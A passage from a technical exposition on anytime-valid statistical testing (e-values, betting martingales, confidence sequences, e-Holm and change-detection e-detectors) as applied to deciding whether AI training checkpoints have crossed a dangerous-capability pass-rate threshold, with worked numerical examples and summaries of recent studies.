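Markov's inequality covers one look at the results, at a time fixed in advance. To cover every look, imagine that the sceptic plans to stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, or after N tasks if it never does. Every bet is fair or unfavourable whatever happened before it, so no plan for when to quit can raise the sceptic's expected final wealth above 1. Applying Markov's inequality to that final wealth shows that it is at least 20 with a probability of at most 5%. But the final wealth is at least 20 exactly when the wealth has reached 20 at some point during the N tasks. Since N can be as large as one likes,

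P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) describes it as, in principle, a generalization of Markov's inequality. It lets the developer check the wealth after every task and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The developer can also stop earlier for any reason, or add tasks later, continuing from the same wealth.

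An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever one stops. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) warns that a series of e-values is not automatically an e-process. For example, Ramdas and Wang's "all-or-nothing" e-value equals 20 if an ordinary 5% test rejects the null hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value under the null is at most 1 at any one sample size. A developer that recalculated it after every task and stopped at the first 20 would raise the false-positive rate, as repeated peeking does with any ordinary test. A running product avoids this problem if each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, given all the earlier results, because low multipliers from earlier results stay in the product.

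For the same reason, the developer must not erase those losses by starting again. If it abandons a losing bet and tests the same version with a new unit, it is running another test, and three such attempts could produce a false crossing up to 15% of the time.

### Betting on tasks

The general multiplier for one task is

1 + λ(x − p₀),

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the highest pass rate that the null hypothesis allows, and λ is the size of the bet. If the true pass rate is p, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ(p − p₀). As long as λ isn't negative, this is at most 1 for every p at or below p₀, so one bet covers the whole null hypothesis. Keeping λ at or below 1/p₀ ensures that the wealth never becomes negative.

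With p₀ = 0.70 and λ = 0.476, a pass gives 1 + 0.476 × 0.3 = 1.143 and a failure gives 1 − 0.476 × 0.7 = 0.667. These are the ratios 0.8/0.7 and 0.2/0.3 from Wald's comparison of 80% with 70%, so the sceptic's wealth is the likelihood ratio. In general, the bet that matches a likelihood ratio for p₁ against p₀ is

λ = (p₁ − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)).

The betting form is more flexible because, as Ramdas and Wang show, it works for any score between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed. A half-correct answer would multiply the wealth by 1 + 0.476 × (0.5 − 0.7), or about 0.90.

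Here is one short test, in which the version fails the third and twelfth tasks and passes the rest:

| Tasks | Results | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 1.14 |
| 2 | Pass | 1.31 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.87 |
| 4–11 | 8 passes | 2.53 |
| 12 | Fail | 1.69 |
| 13–20 | 8 passes | 4.92 |
| 21–30 | 10 passes | 18.69 |
| 31 | Pass | 21.36 |

The developer can reject a true pass rate of 70% or less after 29 passes in 31 tasks. To show that the version's true pass rate is above 80%, the developer would set p₀ to 0.80 and need stronger results.

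The 5% limit is conservative. If the developer stops after at most 100 tasks, a version at exactly 70% falsely crosses the threshold only about 2.7% of the time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) accounts for such gaps. Some of the expected wealth is in tests that haven't reached 20 when the developer runs out of tasks, and some is lost when the true pass rate is below p₀, because the bets then lose on average. Successful tests also tend to overshoot 20, as this one did by finishing at 21.36. With no limit on the number of tasks, the false-crossing rate for a version at 70% rises to about 4.7%.

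### How much to bet

The choice of λ, like the choice of pass rates in Wald's test, affects the length of the test but not the 5% limit on false crossings. For three bets against 70%, the table gives the approximate number of tasks needed for the wealth to reach 20, calculated from the average change in its logarithm.

| λ | Suited to a true pass rate of | Tasks if the rate is 80% | Tasks if the rate is 90% |
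|---|---|---|---|
| 0.238 | 75% | 160 | 68 |
| 0.476 | 80% | 116 | 38 |
| 0.952 | 90% | Wealth tends to shrink | 26 |

At a true pass rate of 80%, the largest bet typically loses money even though its expected multiplier is 1.095. A few very lucky sequences account for the high expected value. In a typical sequence, the gains from passes don't make up for the failures, each of which removes two-thirds of the wealth. The expected logarithm of the multiplier describes the typical sequence better, because the logarithms of successive multipliers add. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) traces the idea of maximizing the expected logarithm to a 1956 paper by John Kelly on gambling.

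The developer doesn't know the true pass rate, so it can't pick the best row. It can instead choose the bet with the highest growth in the worst case. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019) call this approach GROW in *Safe Testing*. If the developer cares about any pass rate of 80% or more, the worst case is 80%, because with λ = 0.476 a higher pass rate makes the wealth grow faster. GROW then gives the middle bet in the table.

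Another solution is to divide the starting unit between several bets and add the results. If half goes on the bet for 80% and half on the bet for 90%, the total is still an e-process. At a true pass rate of 90%, the total reaches 20 after about 32 tasks instead of 38. At 80%, it may need up to 27 extra tasks, because the half on the 80% bet has to grow nearly 40-fold.

The developer can also adjust λ during the test, using the pass rate so far as its estimate. This is valid as long as it sets each bet before drawing the task and seeing the result. A developer that looked at the next task first and bet heavily whenever it was easy could make money from a version whose true pass rate was well below 70%.

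### Confidence sequences

A developer may want a range for the true pass rate as well as a verdict. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate 95% of the time if the developer calculates it once, at a planned sample size. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each task, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. Darling and Robbins published early work on confidence sequences in 1967. Howard, Ramdas, McAuliffe and Sekhon developed versions in 2021 that need few assumptions about the data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas later used betting to produce narrower intervals for scores with known limits.

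In the betting method, a separate sceptic bets against each candidate pass rate from 0% to 100%. The confidence sequence contains the candidates whose sceptics haven't yet multiplied their starting money by 20. It excludes the true rate only if the sceptic betting against that rate reaches this threshold, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%.

One simple version spreads each sceptic's starting unit evenly over all possible alternative rates. After k passes in n tasks, a candidate m remains in the interval if

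C(n, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > 1/(20(n + 1)).

With 80 passes in 100 tasks, the anytime-valid interval runs from 65% to 91%, compared with 72% to 88% for an ordinary interval. With 320 passes in 400 tasks, it runs from 73% to 86%, compared with 76% to 84%. The anytime-valid interval is wider, but the developer can stop as soon as it looks narrow enough and still rely on its coverage. The Bayesian intervals in Pilditch's stopping tool don't have that guarantee.

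### Crossed, cleared or undecided

A test against 70% can show that a version has crossed, but low wealth doesn't show that it is safe. The developer can run a second e-process on the same results, with the null hypothesis that the true pass rate is 80% or more. This sceptic bets on failures, using the multiplier

1 − λ(x − 0.80).

With λ = 0.625, a pass multiplies the wealth by 7/8 and a failure by 3/2. The developer declares the version "crossed" if the first e-process reaches 20 and "cleared" if the second does, and treats it as undecided until then.

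Each e-process can use the full 5% error rate. A pass rate can't be both at most 70% and at least 80%, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and at most one of the tests can falsely reject. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for its own pair of tests.

With these two bets, each multiplier in one e-process is the inverse of its counterpart in the other, so the pair gives the same verdicts as Wald's test with boundaries at 20 and 1/20. But the developer can change either bet during the test, or stop without a verdict and resume later. If the developer stops after 100 tasks, about 40% of versions at either 70% or 80% will still be undecided and will need a rule like the one for a capped Wald test.

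A developer could also use 80% as the cutoff for both tests, so that "crossed" means above the threshold and "cleared" means below it. A version at exactly 80% would then remain undecided at least 90% of the time, however many tasks it attempted.

### Stopping a poker match at the right time

Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, measured the effect of watching an ordinary confidence interval and stopping when it suits the evaluator. They studied AI agents playing poker, where luck strongly affects results and each hand can cost $0.07 to $0.30 in computing. They used 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents. They subtracted each configuration's average result, so that any apparent advantage would be due to chance, and then drew 2,000 simulated leaderboard entries of 5,000 hands each.

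A simulated evaluator checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped the first time the interval excluded zero. This produced a false claim in 1,227 of the 2,000 entries, or 61.35%, and half of those claims came within 59 hands. Li and colleagues then calculated two confidence sequences at the point of each false claim. One contained zero in all 1,227 cases and the other in 1,226.

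The two sequences performed differently when the evaluator used them from the start. The first uses known limits on the size of a result, and its guarantee is exact when those limits are justified in advance. It produced no false claims in 2,000 entries, although here the limits came from the simulated data themselves. The second relies on an approximation that improves with more data, and it produced false claims in 10.4% of entries, twice the intended rate. It still detected every advantage of 0.2 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hand that Li and colleagues added, after a median of 173 hands, and 81.2% of advantages half that size, after a median of about 960.

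The exact sequence is slow in poker because a single hand can win or lose a great deal. If results range from −B to B, its margin of error after t hands is at least

4B × ln(2/α)/t,

however consistent the results are. With B at 200 big blinds, a margin of 1 big blind takes at least 2,951 hands. Li and colleagues also used a method that removes much of the luck from each hand and cuts the variance by a median factor of 54. The approximate sequence then needed 74 times fewer hands to reach that margin, while the exact one needed only 1.37 times fewer. Tests of dangerous capabilities with pass-or-fail tasks avoid most of this difficulty, because every result is 0 or 1. With only 100 tasks, a developer has little reason to accept an approximate guarantee.

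Li and colleagues recommend publishing the results in order up to the stopping point, with the stopping rule and all the settings. An outsider can then recalculate the interval at that point without rerunning anything. For a capability test, the equivalent record would be the sequence of passes and failures and the rule for setting λ.

### Choosing which questions to grade

A confidence sequence also lets an evaluator choose the next question based on earlier answers. *CELEUS* (2026) applies this to large question sets where grading is expensive. A small model predicts how the tested model will do on each question, and the evaluator mostly grades the questions where the prediction seems least certain. To avoid bias, the evaluator gives more weight to graded questions that were unlikely to be selected.

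In a simulation with intended error rates of 5%, the final intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the e-process methods. Cer-Eval used the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval, which its guarantee didn't allow for.

On three public question sets, the evaluator continued until the interval was 5 percentage points wide. The table gives the median number of graded questions.

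| Question set | Total questions | Standard e-process | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The savings were 54% to 62%. Much of this came from a better way of drawing questions from a fixed set, which saved 37% to 46% even without the small model's predictions. The method needs the tested model's answers to every question before it starts, so it saves on grading but not on running the model. It is therefore better suited to tests in which experts grade long answers about biology than to automated coding tests.

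*CELEUS* is much less useful for a small test because it adds a margin to cover the difference between the available questions and all questions of the same kind. With its settings, this margin is about 0.4 percentage points for MMLU, but it would be 15 points in each direction for a set of 100 tasks, and clever selection can't make up for having so few tasks.

Predictions from older models can also mislead. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) compared confidence sequences based on likelihood ratios with ones based on bets like those above, using simulated sets of 500 questions. When the evaluator knew the model's true chance of answering each question correctly, the likelihood-ratio version usually needed fewer questions. When the evaluator had to predict those chances from earlier models, neither version did best in every setting, but the betting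 version did better when the new model was unlike its predecessors.

Drawing questions uniformly at random was consistently competitive with more elaborate rules and sometimes better. If the evaluator rarely selects certain questions, those questions carry heavy weights, and bets have to stay small so that one surprising answer cannot wipe out the sceptic's wealth. Developers looking for unexpected jumps in ability have especially good reason to prefer random questions, because predictions based on earlier models would miss a jump.

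In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used the older group sequential approach instead. They applied it to results from 206 models that handle both images and text, on 31 benchmarks, and found that stopping at a margin of 2.5 points saved 80% of the testing. They also propose a rule that ends a test once a model is confidently above or below a threshold, and suggest using early stopping to sort through hundreds of checkpoints. Their method assumes a maximum number of looks fixed in advance, so a developer can stop early but can't extend the test past that maximum, which an e-process would allow. They left out corrections for comparing many models, which a developer screening hundreds of checkpoints would need.

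### Auditors who search for weak spots

Zhou and colleagues go further and let an auditor choose any kind of question next. The auditor looks for a failure mode, defined as a group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total and on which the system scores below a set level. Two e-processes run side by side. One tests the claim that no failure mode exists, and the other the claim that the auditor's strategy will find one. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 20, and is inconclusive if neither does.

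Proving a weakness once it is found is much quicker than proving that none exists. Zhou and colleagues show that no anytime-valid test can meaningfully reject an auditor's claim of a weakness until the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance, because the search might still succeed. The budget therefore determines how demanding the audit is.

The simulated audits used difficult science questions to test systems with weaknesses in chemistry, and each audit was repeated 100 times. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 questions. For auditors who had to learn where to look, the most successful method estimated the failure rate as it went and split its stake between different possible starting points for the weakness. Auditors with a fixed plan often missed the weakness and passed the faulty system.

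The team also audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weaker categories without prior information about which they were.

A developer could instead search for a narrow area in which a model is dangerously capable even though its average score is below the threshold. Finding one would be real evidence of danger. But questions chosen this way can't establish the model's average pass rate, and how much a failed search reassures depends on the searcher's skill. Zhou and colleagues warn against general claims of robustness based on a weak auditor's results.

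### The price of stopping early

Being able to stop early reduces power. In the running example, a fixed test of 100 tasks against a null hypothesis of 70% detects a version at 80% about 74% of the time. The betting test with λ = 0.476 detects it within 100 tasks about 56% of the time. For a version at 85%, the figures are about 98% for the fixed test and 92% for the betting test.

Betting compares better with the fixed test if the developer can add tasks. To detect a version at 80% with 95% probability, the developer has to plan for up to about 300 tasks, compared with 199 for the fixed test, but will stop after about 115 on average. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports the same pattern, with a larger planned maximum and an actual sample that is often smaller.

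*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives an example with larger samples, comparing tests at the 1% level for an effect that a fixed test of 2,676 observations would detect 95% of the time. At that sample size, the anytime-valid test detects the effect only 73% of the time. If researchers can continue for as long as necessary, it always detects the effect eventually, after 1,806 observations on average. When there is no effect, however, the test usually continues indefinitely without a result, so researchers with a limited budget still need to set a maximum sample size.

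Sequential tests lose more power when the effect size is unknown. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give a standard example with 100 observations where the usual fixed-sample test has 91% power. A sequential likelihood ratio test has 79% power if the researcher knows the true effect in advance, but 47% if they estimate it during the test by maximum likelihood. This is a good reason for a developer with few tasks to set λ from the threshold instead of learning it during the test.

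Koning and van Meer nevertheless show that an anytime-valid test can match any fixed test at its planned sample size. The developer tracks the probability that the fixed test will end in rejection, given the results so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the fixed test requires 78 passes in 100 tasks, and a version has passed 50 of the first 60. It needs 28 more passes in the remaining 40 tasks. A version with a true pass rate of 70% would do this about 58% of the time. If the developer has to stop after those 60 tasks, it can run an entirely new test at a significance level of 58%, and the overall chance of a false crossing is still at most 5%.

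This method keeps the full power of the fixed test because it almost never stops early. It can't declare a crossing until the 78th pass, which for a version at 80% comes after 97 or 98 tasks on average. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) describes this trade-off as unavoidable, because a test can keep the fixed test's power at its planned size only by giving up early stopping. Koning and van Meer's method is the better choice when the developer has exactly 100 tasks and can't get more. If the pool is large and each attempt is expensive, betting usually takes fewer attempts, except when versions are close to the boundary. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI benchmarks, also finds that separating two models of similar ability may take almost the full set of questions.

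## Combining evidence across checkpoints whose capability changes

In an anytime-valid test of a single version, every task adds evidence about the same true pass rate. During a training run, that rate can change because each checkpoint is a different model. If the fifth checkpoint passes 90 of 100 tasks, a developer cannot infer anything about the sixth's pass rate without an assumption about how training changes ability. To pool results from 20 checkpoints, the developer therefore has to test a claim about the run as a whole.

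### The joint null

The usual claim is that no checkpoint so far has crossed. The running example guards against false crossings at a true pass rate of 70%, so the joint null hypothesis after t checkpoints is

p₁ ≤ 70%, p₂ ≤ 70%, …, pₜ ≤ 70%,

where pₜ is the true pass rate of checkpoint t. Rejecting it establishes that at least one of these checkpoints is above 70%, or above 80% if the developer puts that figure in the null hypothesis. In either case, the rejection doesn't identify the checkpoint or show that the newest one has crossed. It can still be enough to act on. If a developer stores all the checkpoints of a run in one place, a crossing anywhere in the run is a reason to protect them all.

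To clear a whole run, the developer has to reject the claim that at least one checkpoint has reached 80%. The lowest of the 20 checkpoints' e-values against 80% is an e-value for that claim, because if a checkpoint has reached 80%, the lowest e-value can't exceed that checkpoint's own. The developer can therefore clear the run once every checkpoint's e-value reaches 20, with no correction for the number of checkpoints. This is the betting version of the rule that Berger applied to upholstery fabric.

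### If capability never falls

If the true pass rate never falls during training, then whenever any checkpoint so far has crossed the threshold, the newest one has too. Rejecting the joint null hypothesis that no checkpoint has crossed therefore establishes that the newest one has. Showing that the newest checkpoint is below the threshold also shows that every earlier one is.

The assumption is doubtful even in ordinary training, where ability fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next. A weaker assumption, that the true pass rate never drops more than 2 percentage points below its earlier peak, is easier to defend. Under it, rejecting the joint null at 70% shows that the newest checkpoint's pass rate is above 68%.

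Larger falls are likely after safety training, which can teach a model to refuse the tasks in the test. A variant specialised for programming may lose some of its knowledge of biology. When a developer restarts training from an earlier checkpoint with different data, the order in which it saved the checkpoints no longer shows which is more capable. Relying on the assumption in these cases can cause both kinds of error. The developer may declare a crossing for a new checkpoint when only an older one crossed, or clear an older checkpoint because a later one scored low.

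### Averaging and multiplying e-values

With the bet from the previous section, a pass multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 8/7 and a failure by 2/3. A checkpoint that passes k of 100 tasks therefore ends with an e-value of

(8/7)ᵏ × (2/3)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

A score of 70 gives an e-value of 0.06, a score of 80 gives 13, and a score of 87 gives 570. The simplest way to test 20 checkpoints is to divide the 5% error budget equally among them and require an e-value of 20/0.05 = 400 from any one of them. A checkpoint needs 87 passes to reach that, compared with 83 for the ordinary Bonferroni test. A larger bet, suited to a true pass rate of 85%, lowers the requirement to 85 passes, which is still two more than Bonferroni requires.

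Merging several e-values is simpler than merging several p-values, which Ramdas and Wang count as a major point in favour of e-values. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, even when the results depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The developer can therefore reject the joint null when the 20 e-values average at least 20, which means they total at least 400. The total reaches 400 whenever a single e-value does, and sometimes when none does. Since e-values can't be negative, the total never falls as results arrive, so the developer can check it after every checkpoint. The developer can give every checkpoint the same tasks, as long as it hasn't adapted the models to those tasks.

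Multiplying e-values requires the stronger condition that each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, call such e-values sequential. The running product of sequential e-values is an e-process. E-values computed from new tasks for each checkpoint meet this condition, even if the developer changes the model in response to earlier results.

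Reusing the same tasks across checkpoints generally breaks the requirement that each e-value have an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier scores. Suppose two checkpoints each have a true pass rate of 70% and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. If the first scores 78, the tasks are probably easy, and the second's expected e-value on the same tasks is about 5. For 20 such checkpoints, the product of the e-values ends at 20 or more in about 9% of runs. If the checkpoints all passed exactly the same tasks, the figure would be about 11%, because any score of 76 or more would be counted as new evidence 20 times.

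Vovk and Wang also describe compromises, such as multiplying the e-values in every possible pair and averaging the products. This method also requires sequential e-values, though *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) shows that a suitable negative dependence is enough. The table compares the rules for four possible training runs. Because shared tasks create positive dependence, a developer that has reused its tasks can rely only on the columns for the highest e-value and the average.

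| Scores of the 20 checkpoints | Highest e-value (needs 400) | Average (needs 20) | Average over pairs (needs 20) | Product (needs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All score 80 | 13 | 13 | 172 | Over 10²² |
| Scores climb from 66 to 85, one point at a time | 194 | 23 | 421 | 19 |
| Sixteen score 70, then four score 84 | 113 | 23 | 407 | Under 10⁻¹¹ |
| Nineteen score 70, then one scores 87 | 570 | 29 | 3 | Under 10⁻²⁰ |

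Averaging is useful when a few checkpoints each provide moderate evidence, as in the two middle rows. It doesn't reject when all 20 checkpoints score 80, which is reasonable if they share tasks, because one easy draw could explain all the scores. If each checkpoint gets new tasks, 1,600 passes in 2,000 attempts are overwhelming evidence, and the product passes 20 at the second checkpoint. However, this requires writing 2,000 tasks instead of 100.

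### Which checkpoint crossed

To find out which checkpoint crossed, the developer can use closed testing, which declares a crossing for a checkpoint only after rejecting the joint null for every group that contains it. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, test each group with the average of its e-values. They prove that this procedure, called e-Holm, reduces to a single requirement. At the 5% level, a checkpoint has crossed if its e-value is at least

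20 + the sum of (20 − eⱼ) over every checkpoint j whose e-value eⱼ is below 20.

If the other 19 checkpoints have e-values near zero, a checkpoint needs an e-value of about 400, the same as under Bonferroni. Each other checkpoint whose e-value reaches 20 lowers this requirement by up to 20. If ten of the 20 checkpoints have clearly crossed the threshold, for example, the requirement is at most 220. This procedure can therefore make the first crossing easier to declare, which the ordinary Holm procedure never does.

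The developer may be able to show that some checkpoint crossed the threshold without being able to say which. Hartog and Lei give the example of three e-values of 25, 25 and 10. Their average is 20, which rejects the joint null, but the average of the 10 and either 25 is only 17.5, which is too low to identify either checkpoint. The same thing happens in the run whose scores climb from 66 to 85. Its average e-value of 23 rejects the joint null, but identifying any one checkpoint requires an e-value of about 289, and the highest is 194. The developer could resolve this by giving the last checkpoint a few new tasks, since three passes in a row would raise its e-value to 290.

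Training order can also help. Hartog and Lei's e-Fallback adapts a method for testing hypotheses in a fixed order. Each checkpoint starts with an equal share of the weight, here one twentieth. When a group leaves a checkpoint out, its share passes to the next checkpoint in the group, so late checkpoints tend to count for more. In the climbing run, the full set of 20 is the hardest to reject of the groups that contain the last checkpoint. Its average e-value is 23, so e-Fallback declares that the last checkpoint has crossed. The verdict on a checkpoint doesn't depend on later ones, so the developer can reach it immediately. Early crossings are harder to identify, and the first checkpoint would need an e-value of 400.

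The guarantee holds whenever the developer looks, but only if each e-process remains valid given the results of all the checkpoints. Reusing tasks across checkpoints can break this condition. For example, a developer that knows from the nineteenth checkpoint which tasks are easy could stop testing the twentieth right after a run of easy tasks. The developer should therefore fix the number of shared tasks in advance and use new tasks if it extends the test.

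Hartog and Lei simulated 20 hypotheses, five of them false, and compared e-Holm with Holm's method applied to p-values that are valid under continuous monitoring. E-Holm never made its first rejection later than Holm's method did. It was faster in at least 5% of runs, typically saving 10% or more of the observations. They acknowledge that e-values can be much less powerful than p-values when the sample size is fixed and good p-values exist. In the climbing run, for example, the ordinary Bonferroni bar of 83 passes would have identified the last three checkpoints without any extra tasks. As with a single version, e-values are worth using only when the developer stops some tests early or extends others.

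### How early low scores hide a late crossing

The product in the table was tiny whenever most checkpoints scored 70, because each such checkpoint leaves the sceptic with 6% of the previous wealth. Ten in a row reduce 1 unit to less than a trillionth. If the eleventh and all later checkpoints score 85, each multiplies the wealth by 194, and the sceptic needs six of them to reach 20 but would have needed only one after starting with 1 unit at the eleventh.

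The sceptic can limit losses by betting only part of the wealth. In Vovk and Wang's general scheme, the sceptic chooses before each checkpoint what fraction to bet on the next e-value. Betting half each time means losing at most half the wealth per checkpoint, which cuts the delay from six checkpoints to three. A developer that is sure the early checkpoints are weak could bet nothing on them.

### Starting a new bet at every checkpoint

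Engineers who monitor a factory process face the same difficulty, since the process may run well for months before a fault develops. Their solution is to treat every moment as a possible starting point for the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, apply it to e-values. Imagine that a new sceptic arrives with 1 unit just before each checkpoint and bets on all the results from then on. If eₜ is the e-value of checkpoint t on new tasks, the combined wealth of all the sceptics is

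Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × eₜ, starting from M₀ = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts form, named after two statisticians who worked on the problem in the 1960s. The CUSUM form follows only the richest sceptic:

Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, 1) × eₜ.

The best-known tool for this kind of monitoring is the CUSUM chart, published by Page in 1954. It keeps Wald's running total of log-likelihood ratios, but if the total has fallen below zero, it resets it to zero before adding the next result. Evidence against a crossing therefore can't accumulate over the early checkpoints, and the chart detects a late crossing as quickly as an early one.

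Both forms are e-detectors. An e-detector is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value, whenever monitoring stops, is at most the expected number of checkpoints tested, provided no checkpoint has crossed the capability threshold. Both forms meet this limit because one sceptic arrives per checkpoint and each sceptic's expected wealth is at most 1. If the developer raises an alarm when Mₜ reaches b, the expected number of checkpoints before a false alarm is at least b, because Mₜ is at least b at the alarm. This expected number is called the average run length.

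When the distributions before and after the change are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same average run length. Shin and colleagues extend the approach to unknown distributions. The checkpoints before a crossing don't need to be equally capable. Their true pass rates can drift from 56% to 69%, because each new e-value still has an expected value of at most 1. At the same alarm level, the Shiryaev–Roberts form never raises the alarm later than CUSUM, so Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when the developer can't calculate a lower level for CUSUM.

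One example applies the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins over eight basketball seasons, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. The method was set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, and it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

The next table shows how many checkpoints each method needs to detect a crossing in the running example. Checkpoints score 70 before the crossing and 85 from the crossing onwards, and each is tested on new tasks.

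| Method | Crossing at checkpoint 1 | At checkpoint 6 | At checkpoint 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, alarm at 20 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Half the wealth staked each time, alarm at 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, alarm at 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, alarm at 400 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted starts, alarm at 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Average time between false alarms

The fastest method in the table has the weakest protection against false alarms. With an alarm level of 20, it guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 checkpoints. The run is 20 checkpoints long, so this guarantee would allow a false alarm in every run.

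An average run length still differs from a family-wise error rate at higher alarm levels. In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out that a method with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If the process never changes, a developer that monitors until the first alarm will always stop at a false one. The family-wise error rate is therefore 100%, even if the average wait is 10,000 observations.

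An average can also conceal early errors. A method that raised a false alarm at the first checkpoint half the time, and otherwise waited until the 800th, would have an average run length of about 400. E-detectors exclude this possibility. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that the chance of a false alarm within t checkpoints is at most

t/b.

With b = 400, that is 0.25% for one checkpoint and 5% for 20, the same as under the Bonferroni correction. Over 200 checkpoints it rises to 50%. A developer that can state the maximum length of a run can therefore choose b to turn the average run length into an ordinary error limit.

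If the length is unknown, the developer can use the weighted starts in the table, giving the sceptics unequal starting sums that add up to 1, such as 1/(t(t + 1)) for the sceptic who arrives at checkpoint t. The total wealth, including the money of sceptics who haven't started betting, is then an e-process, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20 is at most 5%. Late sceptics start with less, so late crossings take longer to detect, but Shin and colleagues note that the delay typically grows only with the logarithm of the waiting time. In the example, the eleventh sceptic starts with 1/132 of a unit, and a second checkpoint at 85 more than offsets this small start.

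In the audits by Zhou and colleagues, weighted starts made little difference when the bets were fixed. They helped when the auditor could adjust the bets, because an auditor who starts afresh can fit the bets to the weakness it has found. With fixed bets, weighted starts help only by avoiding the earlier losses, so their advantage should be greater after ten weak checkpoints than after a short search.

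A developer may also monitor several dangers at once, each with its own series of scores. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, strict control of the false discovery rate can make late changes slow to detect, because the alarm level keeps rising until a change occurs. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called "error over patience", which divides the error rate by the expected monitoring time. For K series, a total error limit of q and an expected duration of at most B checkpoints, an alarm level of KB/q is enough. With three dangers, 20 checkpoints and a 5% limit, the level is 1,200, and a single checkpoint needs 89 passes to reach it instead of 87.

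For a training run with a clear end, the weighted starts or an alarm level of 400 is better, since one false crossing can have serious consequences and the extra delay is about one checkpoint. An average run length is better for a deployed system that the developer updates indefinitely, where staff can investigate an occasional false alarm and resume monitoring.

### Leaderboards that stay valid as results arrive

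A leaderboard also compares many models at once, and its readers look at it after every update. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called BB-EDGE. It runs an e-process for each claim that one model is better than another, updates every e-process after each complete rerun of the benchmark, and applies e-Holm to decide which claims to report. Pairs without enough evidence remain unresolved. e-Holm allows for the dependence between claims that arises because every model answers the same questions.

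Gao and colleagues first simulated ten models answering 100 questions, with up to 100 reruns. They repeated the simulation 500 times in each of four settings. Ranking by average score produced at least one false claim in every repetition. Paired t-tests with Holm's correction, repeated after each rerun, did so in 21% to 30% of repetitions. An existing e-process method had an error rate of 0.6% when questions were independent and behaved alike. Its error rate was 39% to 90% when answers were correlated within groups of questions, when different questions were hard for different models, or both. BB-EDGE made no false claims in any setting. Its bets are proportional to each group's share of the benchmark, so it can't accumulate evidence from questions that happen to favour one model.

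They then tested ten open models on four real benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BB-EDGE resolved 41 of the 45 pairs after two reruns. The fastest alternative with the same guarantee needed six, so BB-EDGE used 67% fewer queries. Three closely matched models remained unresolved after 20 reruns. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking from that run alone differed from the 20-run ranking, always because of those three models.

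A pilot run can reduce the work further. In the simulations, BB-EDGE needed about 24 reruns to establish which four models were best when it tested every pair. When it compared only four candidates, chosen using separate pilot data, with the other six models, it needed about 12 in the simplest setting. A developer could likewise use a small pilot to choose which checkpoints to test fully, provided that it leaves the pilot results out of the final evidence.

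The guarantee covers performance on one fixed set of questions, not a model's true pass rate. The method would therefore suit a threshold defined as a reference model's performance on the same tasks. Comparing 20 checkpoints with that model would mean testing 20 claims, and e-Holm would not require an e-value above 400 for any of them. If the developer later added tasks, the threshold would change. Gao and colleagues handle such updates by restarting every e-process at 1 and dividing the error budget among the benchmark's versions.
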